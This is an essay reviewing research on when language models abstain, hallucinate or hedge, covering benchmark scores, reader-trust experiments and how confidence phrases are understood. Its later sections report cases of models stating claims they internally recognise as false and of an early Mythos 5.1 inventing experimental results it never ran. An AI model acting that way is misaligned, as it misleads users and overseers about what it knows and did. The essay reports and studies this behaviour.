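The developers of the best-known chatbots rarely let outsiders examine their models' internal activity. Outsiders can still measure how often these models abstain or answer wrongly, and test how readers interpret the answers.

### How often current models abstain

Declan Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover business, law, health, software and other fields, and models must answer them without searching the web. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. In the first results, from November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

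Scores have risen a great deal since then. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. This version leaves out the questions that had become too easy. The model answered 79% correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2, this is 12/21, or about 57%, so when the model didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer. The share of all its answers that were false is much lower, at about 13%.

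| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 65% | 1% to 4% | at least 33% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (earlier leaderboard) | 50% to 65% | 6% to 21% | 14% to 43% | 13% to 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (earlier leaderboard) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The ranges follow from the rankings. For example, Gemini 4 Argon wasn't in the top three in December, when the third-highest net score was 64. With its hallucination rate of 4%, it would have made the top three if it had got much more than 65% of the questions right. The last two rows come from a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published before Fable 5.2 came out. On that leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 had 43.

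When they lack the right answer, Fable 5.2 usually guesses, while Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declines to answer. Which is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which puts Fable ahead. With a penalty of three points, Fable would score 43, and Gemini would need to answer only half of the questions correctly to beat it.

Accuracy hides this difference because it counts wrong answers and abstentions alike. On a leaderboard from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% right. But its net score was only 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong and abstained on only 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 with at most 56% right, so it got at most 23% wrong. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model that gave many more wrong answers. Similarly, *Behold Mythos!* reports that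 Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy when it came out but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

The hallucination rate is also misleading without the accuracy. On the leaderboard that GPT-6 Astra led, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can probably answer very few of the questions correctly.

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 12 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly fell by 12, while the share declined or partly answered stayed at 9%. This fits Yona and colleagues' view that models make fewer errors mainly because they learn more facts, but the support is weak because the two leaderboards may have used different questions.

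A newer model can also abstain less than the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the benchmark's public questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score of 57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error. Fable 5.1, which is the same model with different safeguards, scored 14 points lower on the leaderboard, so small differences between scores from different testers shouldn't be taken seriously.

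All these figures are for difficult questions answered without web access. A chatbot that can search will probably make fewer errors of this kind, and most users ask easier questions.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A model should decline to answer some questions however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out.

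The researchers, from Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the cases into six types:

| Type | Why the model should abstain |
| --- | --- |
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training |
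| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views |
| Underspecified context | The background leaves out a necessary fact |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking |

Some of the questions were maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as an abstention, for instance one that pointed out what was missing. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

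The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They nearly always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, but hardly ever on a set of medical questions with missing information. Size made almost no difference to how well they abstained, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising result was that two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. They did worse even on maths, where s1.1 often made up missing information and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

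The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. This is weak evidence that they recognised the problem and ignored it, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself, so it also expressed doubt about questions it could answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports better evidence that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so.

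Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general. Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training, provides some further support. These models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded correct answers to maths problems and similar tasks, which suggests that the reward may be responsible.

Some later models don't show this weakness, at least on factual questions. The result for Gemini 4 Argon came from a high reasoning setting, and the model still declined to answer at least a third of the questions. Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly and 13% incorrectly at its "high" setting, and 79% and 12% at its maximum, so extra reasoning didn't lead to more wrong answers. But a model can be good at declining obscure factual questions and still fail to notice that a question leaves out a dog's weight. It is still unclear whether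 the best models of late 2026 have overcome the failure on unanswerable questions.

### Why a model abstained

If Gemini 4 Argon declines a question about an obscure tax rule, the cause might be an internal signal that the rule is unfamiliar, like the one in Gemma 2. Or the model might have learned to decline all questions about obscure tax rules, including those it could answer. Or the company that runs the chatbot might have instructed it to be careful about tax. The user sees the same reply in each case, so they can't tell whether it came from a policy or from something like a sense of not knowing.

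Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt that described when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, although the prompt taught them no new facts. The models didn't become much more likely to decline answerable questions, so they must have been able to distinguish many of those from unanswerable ones. The prompt may have led them to use information they already had.

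Abstention rates don't show whether a model declines the right questions. If Gemini 4 Argon declined 33 questions in 100, it might have got 2 of them right by guessing, or 25. In the first case it would have declined mostly questions it couldn't answer, and in the second it would have been far too cautious, but the published rates would be identical. Making it answer every question in a separate round would distinguish the two cases. That still wouldn't show why it declined, because a fixed rule against obscure subjects would also pick out many questions that the model can't answer.

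Readers may not even know which model replied. The public version of Anthropic's model Fable passes some requests to a less capable model when a safety filter flags them, and its leaderboard scores include these cases.

A model may confidently give an answer that it recognises as false or is unsure about. In a test of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions called for them. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but treated them as fairly harmless. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

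A developer can examine a model's activations, which a user can't see. In one coding conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively", though it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language, and at those words the translation described the model as inventing the experiment. The tool's descriptions may be partly wrong, and Anthropic chose this example from conversations it had already flagged as concerning. Still, the example suggests that a model can internally represent a claim as made up while presenting it as a result, which the user could not have learned from the reply.

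### What readers think the model knows

If a model has useful information about its own errors, readers benefit only if the answer conveys it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of it readers pick up. (The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.)

In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, using P(True) for the short-answer questions.

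| Model and type of question | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had much better information. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were right more often than they were. This overestimate is partly because the researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who had used a chatbot on easier questions could reasonably have expected higher scores. But the choice of questions can't easily explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

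A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Participants saw "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

Readers trusted the answers more when the model sounded surer. Longer explanations also raised their trust, but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the hedge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

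Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose hedges already matched, such as "I am not sure" with an answer that had a low token probability. Readers' estimates for these answers were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better, though they were generally still less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. This was a simulation, so no reader used a chatbot that always hedged this way. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or get used to them and stop noticing.

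Matching the hedges to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they agreed with it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. This makes sense, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one, though outside the experiment they could look it up.

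The models in this study are old, and newer ones may hedge more in their ordinary answers. The findings about readers are less likely to be outdated.

### What "very likely" means

Matching hedges to internal confidence works only if the hedges mean roughly the same thing in the model's answers as they do to its readers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what such expressions mean to people with what they mean in GPT-4o's answers. They collected people's ratings of 115 expressions from psychological studies going back to 1967. They also prompted GPT-4o to use such expressions when answering science questions, and found the number for each expression that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

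| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Readers would expect an answer marked "very likely" to be right about 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's answers with that phrase were doubtful. Its answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think", which people take to be the weaker phrase.

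The exact numbers are somewhat suspect. The 0.00 would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it called an answer "likely", which is hard to believe. The model may have used the word only a few times, or the method may have stretched the scale so that the lowest expression fell at zero. The model also chose its words after seeing a list of expressions and five examples, so it may use them differently in ordinary conversation.

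Duan and colleagues also gave each hedge the meaning people usually give it and measured how well the hedges as a whole separated right from wrong answers, so this result doesn't depend on the value of any single phrase. The hedges did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A reader who took its hedges at face value would have trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. With meanings fitted to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.6, so the hedges did carry some information about correctness.

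A model could report its internal state perfectly and still mislead readers. If it wrote "very likely" whenever its internal confidence was 36%, and only then, the phrase would track that confidence exactly, but most readers would trust the answer far too much.

Developers could measure a model's confidence and then choose words that people already understand in the intended way. This seems more practical than giving users a table that translates each of the model's phrases. The same hedge can mean different things on different tasks, so one table for each model wouldn't be enough.
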